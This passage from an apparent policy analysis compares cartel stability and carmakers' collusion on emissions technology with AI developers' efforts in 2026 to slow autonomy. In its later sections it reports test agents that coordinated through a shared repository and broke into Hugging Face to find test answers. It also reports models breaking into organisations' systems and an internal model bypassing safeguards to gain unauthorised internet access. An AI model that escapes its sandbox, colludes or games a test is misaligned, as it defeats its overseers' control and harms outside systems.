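Outside firms could be more dangerous. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel abandoned its agreement in 1994. The cartel was restraining a price, so newcomers only had to build factories and sell below it. Outsiders who want to overtake restrained AI developers must also match their technology. That may take longer, though not much longer if they can build on an open-weight model.

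Members' requests for amnesty often had commercial causes too. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the European Commission about its cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive. Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join, and the cartel no longer had much effect on the price. But Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, another chemical, whose two members controlled the entire world market. So a cartel that officially ended in a confession may already have stopped being worth keeping.

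### The cartels that nobody caught

Prosecutors' samples include only cartels that were detected, and short-lived cartels are more likely to go undetected. Suppose authorities have a 10% chance of uncovering a cartel in each year it operates, so that they uncover 10% of one-year cartels and 65% of ten-year ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average cartel lasts 5.5 years, but the average among those caught is 8.8. Cartels that collapsed quickly because of cheating are therefore probably under-represented in the table of causes.

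Tougher enforcement that works can also raise the average lifespan of the cartels on record. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang's model, as described by Levenstein and Suslow, predicts that the least stable cartels collapse first, leaving longer-lived ones for authorities to find. In the sample of 81 cartels, those that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998.

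Tacit restraint is an even bigger gap in the records, because it leaves no agreement for prosecutors to find. The invented figures below show how omitting it could reverse the apparent effect of the number of firms.

| | 100 industries with three firms | 100 industries with twelve firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back tacitly | 60 | 0 |
| Form a secret cartel | 20 | 20 |
| Share of secret cartels caught | 10% | 30% |
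| Cartels in the records | 2 | 6 |

In this example, industries with three firms are four times as likely to restrain competition, yet they account for only a quarter of the recorded cartels. Larger conspiracies may be easier to catch, because more people know about them and a trade association keeps minutes.

The samples also contain only groups that managed to form a cartel. If having many members mainly makes it hard to reach an agreement, most large groups will have failed before anyone could record them. The large cartels that did form may be unusually well organised, so how long they lasted is weak evidence of a typical group of ten's chances.

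### Cartels that had no need to hide

Legal cartels partly avoid these problems. Finland allowed cartels until the 1990s, and more than 900 registered voluntarily with the authorities, according to the American Economic Association. Some cartels never registered, so researchers cannot tell from the register alone whether an industry had one in a given year.

Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *Cartels Uncovered*, used a hidden Markov model, in which each industry either has a cartel or does not and may switch from year to year. They estimated the chances of switching from incomplete records. They found that Finnish manufacturing cartels rarely ended, and that almost every manufacturing industry had one by 1990. Even a low rate of formation can produce this result if cartels last. Starting with no cartels, if 5% of industries without one form one each year and 1% of cartels end, about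 three-quarters of industries will have one after 40 years. If 10% of cartels end each year, only a third will.

*An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) examines 898 legal Finnish cartels, whose members could write down whatever terms they liked. In manufacturing, the most common kind divided markets by territory or product, and many of these had only two members. Cartels that set quotas wrote more rules for running the agreement. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 109 manufacturing cartels, only a third of the types of clause concerned raising profits, and the rest dealt with keeping the agreement stable.

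American export cartels were also legal, because the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempted associations of exporters from antitrust law if they cooperated only on sales abroad. Dick studied 125 of these associations and estimated a median life of 5.3 years. They lasted longer when they controlled more of the market and broke up sooner when they sold to large buyers, as Stigler would have expected.

But an association could survive without restraining its members. In Dick's data, associations that sold through a common agency had a median life of 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 years for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many of the latter were not fixing prices at all, so their members had no price agreement to cheat on. An AI safety forum could likewise last for decades without any developer giving up a sale.

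### The railway cartel

The Joint Executive Committee, the railway cartel of the 1880s, had only three or four members, yet it was the least stable case in the 2006 survey. It operated before American law prohibited cartels, so the railways could negotiate openly. They agreed on how to divide the freight going east from Chicago, and the committee compiled weekly figures on shipments. A railway could see its share fall without knowing whether a rival had secretly offered shippers a discount or the share had fallen by chance.

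Price wars broke out repeatedly, and economists still disagree about whether each one ended the cartel. Levenstein and Suslow record three periods of cooperation that lasted 1.7 years on average. Stigler's view is that the cartel failed with each price war and the railways then formed a new one, while Green and Porter's is that the price wars enforced a single agreement, which would have lasted much longer. Porter (1983) found that the railways switched between cooperating and competing, so changes in demand alone do not explain the falls in price. Ellison (1994) found more support for Green and Porter's explanation than for Rotemberg and Saloner's theory that price wars happen in booms.

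Grain brokers learned to store their goods in Chicago until the next price war, which made cooperation less profitable for the railways and price wars more attractive to shippers. Companies that expect a pause on AI autonomy to fail could similarly postpone contracts until more autonomous agents arrive.

A pool of about 15 railways in the American South had periods of cooperation that lasted three times as long on average. The southern lines may have been less connected, so they competed for fewer of the same shipments, or they may have been too weak to survive a long price war. Either way, the number of members mattered less than how easily one railway could take another's business.

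### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners formed the Sugar Institute, a trade association, in the late 1920s, when the three largest refiners held about 60% of the market. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin (2001) studied records of its weekly meetings. They found that the Institute made the refiners' terms of business more uniform, so that secret discounts were easier to spot, but did not set prices or output.

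The original rules could not cover every case, and refiners kept finding new ways to compete within them. The members discussed each new practice and wrote a new rule or clarified an old one. Levenstein and Suslow compare the results to legal principles that guided both the refiners' conduct and later rulings. A refiner could also explain an unusual action before its rivals mistook it for cheating. Real cheating still occurred, but the members responded mostly with complaints and revised rules, and their retaliation was limited.

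This is far milder than grim trigger. The regular meetings also addressed Farrell's problem of mismatched triggers, because they let the refiners agree on how to interpret a rule. AI developers who agreed that an agent must ask before spending more than $100 would soon face similar questions, such as whether ten payments of $20 count as one. A written rule could not anticipate every such case, but a standing body could rule on them as they arose.

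### Why talking cartels outgrow silent ones

The laboratory results and the cartel records differ less once they are sorted by whether the firms talked. All 81 international cartels held face-to-face meetings. About 80% exchanged sales information, and about 80% assigned members particular customers or territories. In the experiments by Fonseca and colleagues, the number of firms likewise made no significant difference when participants could exchange messages.

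The best evidence on firms that collude without communicating comes from European merger decisions. *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2011) worked out which markets the European Commission considered prone to tacit collusion after a merger, and found that they were largely markets with two firms of similar size. An earlier version, which covered 62 mergers, reported that the Commission virtually never expected tacit collusion among more than two firms. This fits the experiments, but it shows what officials expected rather than what firms later did. The officials had also read the same theory, so their agreement with it is weak confirmation.

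Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, question whether one model can describe both tacit and overt collusion. The standard repeated game describes tacit collusion better, because it leaves out much of what cartels do when they meet.

Compensation is one example. The makers of vitamin A gave each member a sales quota, and a firm that finished the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from those that had sold too little. Suppose the cartel price is 10 and a unit costs 4 to make. A firm that sells 100 units too many gains 600, but it loses the same 600 if it must then buy 100 units at 10 instead of making them at 4. The other members recover their sales without a price war, and the cartel needs the threat of one only to persuade the firm to pay. The calculation is the same with three members or ten.

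An association also reduces the number of relationships that members must manage. With ten members, it replaces 45 relationships between pairs of members with ten links to a central body. In the European steel cartel, a national association represented each country's producers, so only four to eight parties had to negotiate.

Larger groups may need several attempts to build such an organisation. Swedish brewers spent a decade in mostly unsuccessful talks before forming a cartel in 1894 that lasted eight years. Their next cartel, formed in 1906 with a stronger association, lasted fifty years.

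AI developers could copy cartels' meetings, central reporting and rulings more easily than their compensation. A developer that released an unsupervised agent too early could delay its next product as compensation, but that would not give back the customers or the technical lead it had gained. Its rivals would have to rely more on preventing early releases, or on the threat of a race.

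## Carmakers that agreed to hold back emissions technology

Most of the cartels in those records restrained prices, sales or territories. In three other cases, competition authorities accused vehicle makers of holding back exhaust-cleaning technology. Those firms had to agree on what not to build or not to sell yet, as AI developers would if they held back on autonomy.

### Detroit and the smog devices

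In the early 1950s researchers identified cars as a main cause of smog, and American carmakers came under public pressure to act. On 1 July 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a ruling by the US District Court for the Central District of California, describes the other terms. The companies had to exchange all their technical data on pollution-control devices through a committee of their trade association. No company could publish its development work, announce a device or offer one to the public unless all the others agreed.

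These terms made cheating easy to notice, since a company that wanted to move first had to ask its rivals, who already had its data. Each company also had a veto, so the most reluctant one could hold back the others.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and four carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors), alleging that they had conspired with other vehicle makers to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls. According to The Pop History Dig, the alleged conspiracy ran from 1953 to 1969. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* also reports claims that the carmakers had finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices, and that they had used the agreement to hold down what they paid outsiders for patents. The carmakers denied wrongdoing.

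A grand jury spent eighteen months on the matter without indicting anyone. The Justice Department never proved its case, and the two sides settled without a trial in October 1969, after eight months of negotiation. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), the ruling that approved the settlement, the judge explained that several states and cities wanted the carmakers to admit liability, which would have helped those states and cities claim triple damages. The carmakers would not settle on those terms.

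Twenty-two states, along with cities and individuals, also sued the carmakers. They claimed the companies had delayed positive crankcase ventilation, which returns fumes that leak inside the engine to be burnt, by one model year in California and three in the rest of the country. They also claimed a delay of about three years in California and seven elsewhere for a later, closed version.

No court tested those figures. The plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not part of the case. The judge assumed for argument's sake that the carmakers had agreed to delay some devices, but still dismissed the suits in 1973. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition and gave him no power to make the companies refit old cars for cleaner air. Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) summarises the appeal, which the plaintiffs also lost. The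 judge remarked that the companies' joint efforts had been "less than spectacular" and that some had often used the agreement for selfish ends, but he based these comments on documents, without a trial.

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. It barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). A revised decree, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), prohibited agreements to delay installing a device or to restrict a company's own choice of dates, but allowed joint research. By 1973 even the plaintiffs told the court that the carmakers were "competing like crazy". The decree may not have been the only reason, because the Clean Air Act of 1970 also required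 steep cuts in emissions.

### Three German carmakers and a small tank

Many diesel cars clean their exhaust with selective catalytic reduction. The system sprays AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust, where it turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more fluid removes more pollution, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Carmakers wanted the tank to last until the annual service, so its size limited how much fluid a car could use per kilometre.

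Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014, according to *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the European Commission's competition department. The carmakers also exchanged information about how much fluid they assumed an average car would use. The Commission's official summary of its decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021, in Polish), dates to 25 June 2009 an agreement on small tanks that would hold 8 to 10 litres and last 10,000 km.

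The carmakers could easily check one another's compliance, because their engineers met regularly and emailed one another, and anyone could measure a car's tank once it was on sale. Even so, not all the carmakers kept to the agreed sizes. BMW Group claims in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it consistently built tanks well above those sizes, often by fitting two, and that the Commission recognised this.

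Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote the main economic study of the case, *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*. They suggest that the carmakers could have punished a member by excluding it from future joint research, but lacked the data to tell whether this threat mattered.

The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction of technical development because the firms had stopped competing on how well their cars cleaned the exhaust. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, as saying that the companies "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required". They met to discuss that technology, as EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* explains, and each learned from the meetings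 that its rivals would not use it fully. The Commission only had to show that the conduct could, by its nature, limit development and customers' choice, not that it had made any car dirtier.

This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development as a cartel, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). The Commission reduced every fine by 20% because the charge was new. After further reductions for settling and cooperating, Volkswagen owed €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission dropped a related charge about filters for petrol cars and found no sign that the companies had coordinated on defeat devices, software that makes a car run cleaner during official tests.

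The competition department also listed joint work that it saw no reason to act against. The carmakers had developed software for dosing the fluid, standardised the filler neck so that any bottle or pump would fit, and set minimum quality requirements for parts, which each firm was free to exceed. They had also prepared a common position on future emissions laws, which the department accepted as long as they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

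No carmaker ended the restraint by breaking the agreement. Inspectors arrived in October 2017, three years after the restraint's official end date. Daimler and then Volkswagen asked for leniency. Alé-Chilet and colleagues think the two companies asked because documents from Volkswagen's separate defeat-device scandal were likely to expose the cartel anyway.

### Truck makers and the date of a new standard

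In a 2016 settlement with the European Commission, the truck makers MAN, Daimler, DAF, Iveco and Volvo, which owned Renault Trucks, admitted coordinating their list prices from 1997 to 2011. They also coordinated when to introduce the equipment needed for each new European emissions standard, and how to pass its cost on to customers. At first senior managers met in person, sometimes around trade fairs, and then staff at the companies' German subsidiaries exchanged the information electronically. The cartel ended when inspectors searched the firms in 2011. The Commission fined four of the companies €2.93 billion in total but did not fine MAN, which had revealed the cartel. A sixth maker, Scania, refused to settle, and the Commission fined it €880 million in 2017.

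Because the truck makers also agreed on prices, it is unclear from this case whether an agreement on timing alone would have lasted. A truck maker that introduced cleaner engines early risked a price war as well as a technology race, and the risk of a price war helped to protect the agreement on timing. AI developers who agreed only to limit autonomy would have no price agreement to lose if they broke their agreement.

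| | American smog devices | European trucks | European diesel cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Four sued, others allegedly involved | Six | Three |
| What they restrained | Release of pollution controls (alleged) | Timing of new emissions equipment, and prices | Size and range of AdBlue tanks |
| How rivals could check | Shared data and a veto on announcements | Meetings, then electronic exchanges | Meetings, emails and the cars themselves |
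| Duration | 1953–1969 (alleged) | 1997–2011 | 2009–2014 |
| What ended it | Lawsuit and settlement | Inspections after a member confessed | Unclear; inspections came three years later |

### Why it was safer to fall short together

Alé-Chilet and colleagues asked what the German carmakers gained by agreeing on smaller tanks. A smaller tank was cheaper and left more room in the boot, but any of them could have fitted one without consulting the others. A carmaker with small tanks earns more from sales when its rivals have large ones, because its cars are then cheaper to build and roomier than theirs, so on sales alone each would have preferred its rivals to keep their large tanks. The researchers concluded that the gain must have come from lower expected penalties, including fines, legal costs and damage to reputation.

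In an invented example with two firms, a firm earns 110 from sales but expects to lose 18 in penalties if it is the only one to fit small tanks. If both do, each earns 104 and expects to lose only 2.

| | Firm 2 fits large tanks | Firm 2 fits small tanks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 fits large tanks** | each earns 100 | Firm 1 earns 95, Firm 2 earns 92 |
| **Firm 1 fits small tanks** | Firm 1 earns 92, Firm 2 earns 95 | each earns 102 |

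Neither firm wants to fit small tanks alone, because it would earn 92 instead of 100. But once both have them, neither wants to go back, because it would earn 95 instead of 102. The firms need an agreement to switch together, but they need no threat of retaliation to keep it. This is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement could hold even among very impatient firms. If the expected penalty stayed at 18 however many firms fell short, each would earn only 86 with small tanks, less than the 100 it earns without them, so the firms would have no reason to agree.

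Real carmakers may have been more tempted to break their agreement than the firms in this example. An early attempt to limit tank sizes failed, and an internal report then described an "urgent need for cooperation". In May 2014 Audi warned the others by email that the new European limit, Euro 6, might require larger tanks. Alé-Chilet and colleagues take this as a sign that individual firms had reason to fit larger tanks.

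They give three reasons why falling short together was safer. One is shared blame. When buyers lose trust in a single carmaker, they can switch to its competitors, but they have fewer alternatives when several are caught at once. They estimate that being caught together rather than alone would have reduced the damage to each firm's reputation by 22% for Daimler, 26% for BMW and 43% for Volkswagen.

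Rivals that are all guilty also have a reason not to report each other. If only one of the three carmakers had fitted small tanks, 25% to 47% of its extra profit would have come from sales the other two lost, so they would have had a motive to report it.

Finally, regulators often judge a firm by comparing it with its competitors, so unusually small tanks looked normal when three carmakers used them but would have stood out if only one had. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the three reasons together cut the firms' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million. They could not measure how much each reason contributed because they had only one cartel to study.

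Weak enforcement made it easier for the carmakers to hold back emissions technology. At the time, European regulators tested emissions only in a laboratory, and national governments enforced the limits on their own industries. Carmaking employs about 11% of Germany's manufacturing workers, so the companies may have doubted that German officials would punish all three at once.

### The estimated harm

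The Commission found that the carmakers had avoided cleaning exhaust better than the law required. But Alé-Chilet and colleagues analysed road tests and found that almost three-quarters of the models emitted more than the legal limit, and that the average was three times that limit. Although the cars needed tanks of about 30 litres to comply, the tanks held about 16 on average. The researchers attribute the Commission's milder wording to its limited powers, since national governments decide whether a car meets emissions rules.

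The study compared the actual market with two scenarios without the cartel. In one, the three carmakers would have used about as much fluid as their competitors, which was still too little. In the other, the whole industry would have complied.

| Effect of the cartel, 2007–2018 (€ billion) | Compared with matching competitors | Compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the three carmakers | +0.20 | +0.41 |
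| Profit of other carmakers | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Benefit to car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Damage to health | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Total | −1.57 | −5.57 |

The health figure is the least certain. It depends on valuing each life saved at $7.6 million, although the total would stay negative unless that value fell to about $5 million. It also leaves out some harms, including crop damage and the effects of ozone.

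Alé-Chilet and colleagues consider the fine large enough to make up for the harm, but they use the €2.7 billion fine from before the reductions. The Commission charged €875 million, which is less than their lowest estimate of the harm. That fine is also a weak deterrent, because a cartel that stands to gain €200–410 million is discouraged only if its members expect at least a 23–47% chance of paying it.

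### Comparing the carmakers with AI developers

The three cases show that a small group of rivals can restrain a technology for years. Each of the German carmakers could have fitted a larger tank, but even this expensive and visible piece of engineering did not set off a race. The Detroit agreement survived even though Chrysler insisted on modifying engines while others favoured add-on devices.

This case is hard to apply to AI because the carmakers held back something their customers would not pay for. Alé-Chilet and colleagues found no measurable demand for larger tanks. A compliant tank would have been about 13 litres larger, adding roughly €550 to the cost of a car at €42 a litre. Buyers would also have paid €231 to keep the boot space it took up. A carmaker that broke the agreement would therefore have been almost €800 worse off per car, before any reduction in its expected penalties.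 By contrast, a developer that sells a more autonomous agent than its rivals expects to win customers.

This difference also explains why slow responses did little harm to the agreement. Carmakers design a model years in advance and sell each generation for three to five years, so rivals would have needed years to match a cleaner car. In the earlier models, almost no group could sustain restraint with a lag that long. The carmakers could because a cleaner car took few customers from other carmakers.

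Twenty-one other carmakers, which together earned about half of the market's revenue, were free to sell cleaner diesels. They mostly fitted tanks that were too small as well, so nearly the whole industry held back. These 21 carmakers gained an estimated €327 million in profit by following the three firms that had agreed to hold back into non-compliance, instead of complying on their own. Outsiders in the AI market would have the opposite incentive, because customers want the product that the leaders would be withholding.

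The American outsiders had more influence. They did not make cars, so their devices reached drivers mainly if a carmaker installed them. But if the Justice Department was right that their inventions forced the carmakers to act, the outsiders still ended part of the restraint. Open-weight models could put similar pressure on AI developers, and they can also reach customers directly.

Lawyers and executives made the comparison with carmakers in September 2026, after AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. Clubic, a French technology news site, cited the European carmakers' fine alongside a warning from Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Alford said that a joint agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose AI companies to charges of quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products.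 Such an agreement would closely resemble the tank agreement, but it isn't what supporters of pacing propose.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, distinguished giving up on building better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. The German carmakers gave up on building better cars, whereas a developer that withholds unsupervised agents until it can control them would be waiting for a product to be safe. Zuckerberg was not arguing for an agreement, though, and thinks developers will correct their models' behaviour without one because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

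David Lawrence, a former policy director of the same antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, replied in effect that competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its purpose. He thought the companies should have stressed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence of those protocols.

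The European letter gives some support to Bergmayer's advice. It accepted shared minimum standards that each carmaker could exceed, while the decision condemned an agreement that kept firms from doing better. A common set of safety tests would be a minimum of this kind, but a limit on autonomy would be a maximum, similar in form to the tank agreement but with the opposite purpose.

The reasons that made small tanks safer for the carmakers could also apply to AI developers. If all of them skip an expensive safeguard, they share the blame for an accident, none has much reason to report the others, and the omission looks like normal practice. Agreements to neglect safety could therefore be easier to keep than agreements to limit autonomy, and discussions about limiting autonomy could drift into agreements to neglect safety.

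But shared restraint can also leave a developer that breaks it open to blame. If every rival's agent asks before making a payment, a company whose agent empties a customer's account without asking cannot claim that it followed industry practice. In the two-firm example at the start, an expected penalty of 3 for being the only firm to cheat would cut the cheat's profit from 15 to 12 and lower the critical discount factor from 0.56 to 0.33. Courts, insurers and customers who compare companies could help a group of developers hold back, even if they distrust one another.

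The German engineers kept notes of their meetings, which Alé-Chilet and colleagues take as a sign that the engineers did not expect an antitrust case. They could meet for years without lawyers limiting what they discussed. AI developers know about the 2021 decision, so they would probably have to reach any understanding while talking far less openly than the carmakers did.

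## What AI developers have done since 2023

Investigators used the German carmakers' emails and meeting notes to reconstruct what the firms had agreed and why. Outsiders know about AI developers' restraint mostly from the companies' announcements, which contain only the reasons the companies chose to publish.

### A pause that nobody joined

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and that July announced his own AI company, xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

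A laboratory that paused alone would have lost six months to its rivals, and it could not have checked whether they had stopped too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason why a pause made little sense then. He argues that developers would have had no good use for the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

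If he is right, R was no higher than A in 2023. Each laboratory would have given up sales for very little safety, so a pause would have failed whether there were two laboratories or ten. But he wrote this three years later, as the head of a company that the letter had asked to stop.

### A promise that depends on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place before it builds more dangerous models. It used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

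Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work. Its lead lasts two months if the rival continues at full speed and four if the rival slows to half speed. A rival that slows down therefore gives Anthropic more time to be careful, which is a weak form of reciprocity.

The rule still depends on how close rivals are, not how they behave. A rival only weeks behind would give Anthropic as much reason to press on whether it had restrained itself for a year or been reckless. Each additional strong developer also makes Anthropic less likely to have a lead to use up.

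Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. This is one of the largest sacrifices any developer has described, and Anthropic made it alone.

### The summer's statement and pauses

The July statement by more than 1,100 employees was another appeal addressed to everyone at once. The AI Daily Brief reported that Amodei signed it, as did chief scientists and company co-founders. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. These critics overlook the result in the two-firm table, where each firm can stop but loses by stopping alone. Their objection is stronger against the executives who signed, because they could have offered to stop if others did.

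Anthropic made such an offer at about that time. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic will never have to keep this promise because at least one rival will always refuse. Getting every rival to agree does become harder as the group grows. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 64% with two rivals, 41% with four and 13% with nine.

The first pauses in training followed an accident. In July OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents began to communicate through a software repository that their sandboxes shared, and together broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. OpenAI announced a two-week training pause on 18 August. According to its post *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned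 training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

Anthropic had its own accidents when its models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

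Two rivals therefore held back within the same few weeks. Outsiders could mistake this for tacit coordination, but an accident explains each firm's restraint. This is the reverse of the problem in Green and Porter's model, where weak demand can look like cheating.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to behave as if that attack had happened to it.

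Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination among companies were legally difficult and would need government support. He also proposed limiting any slowdown to the length of the American lead over China.

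According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work.

Four developers had endorsed a slowdown within nine hours, but none had said how much it would slow down. Because the statements set no speed, a company could not break its promise and its rivals had no breach to detect. The statements may still have helped the developers reach an understanding, which Farrell considers harder than keeping one. Each learned that the other three were at least willing to call publicly for a slowdown.

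Altman went further than the other two. He promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators as well and said it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the sale is a real sacrifice because it delays raising money, but investors' doubts could have led to the same decision.

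The reaction outside the four companies was less favorable. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was an attempt at regulatory capture. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

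Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). On his account, Meta will hold back a product it considers unsafe, whatever its rivals do, but has no reason to hold back one it considers safe. The other four would then have to slow down while a well-funded competitor matched only part of their restraint.

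### An agent that exceeded its permissions

OpenAI stopped again later that month, and again after an incident in which, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

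On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI withheld an agent because it could not trust the agent to respect its permissions. Of the steps on record, this is the closest to autonomy restraint in the strict sense. Rivals could see that OpenAI had not released the agent, but they knew the reason only through the press. They could not tell how much OpenAI had lost by withholding it, because an agent that exceeds its permissions may also be hard to sell.

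### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who two weeks earlier had doubted the need for a joint slowdown, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

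The accord fits on one page and has no legal force. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

None of these promises limits what a company may train or sell. The closest is a commitment to controls that keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. A developer that deliberately sold an agent with no approval steps would not break that commitment.

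The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings may matter more than the promises, because the Sugar Institute's meetings allowed the refiners to settle disputes over its rules. Regular meetings would let the AI companies discuss what counts as an unsafe release, within the limits of antitrust law.

On 3 December officials and the six companies set deadlines for some of the promises. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, and they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relaying a report from the news site Semafor, notes that the companies must also monitor their models around "critical areas" that nobody has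 fully defined.

The accord is easier to police than the September endorsements were because it sets deadlines. Rivals can see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, though they will know less about what the auditor may inspect.

### What the companies released meanwhile

| Date in 2026 | Steps to hold back | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
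| 12 September | Heads of four developers endorse a slower pace | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 28 September | OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29–30 September | Six companies sign the accord | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed a training run | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
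| 18 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic gives details of the delay; OpenAI proposes capability limits | |

Anthropic released its next model ten days after its chief executive called for a slower pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to a secondhand source, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google claims that the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. An outsider counting only product releases would have seen no slowdown that autumn.

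These releases broke no commitments. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and the accord does not restrict release dates. Companies finish training a model some time before they sell it, so a pause in September or a delayed training run in November would mostly affect products in 2027. The autumn releases are therefore poor evidence of whether the developers had slowed their research, but they do show that none of the three leaders was willing to stop selling better models while discussing restraint.

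### Two announcements on 30 November

Amodei's second essay detailed Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day wait. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic will postpone training further if necessary. Amodei stressed that no security incident caused the delay.

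He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks would use up half the lead, compared with an eighth to a quarter of the lead over a Chinese developer that is 6 to 12 months behind.

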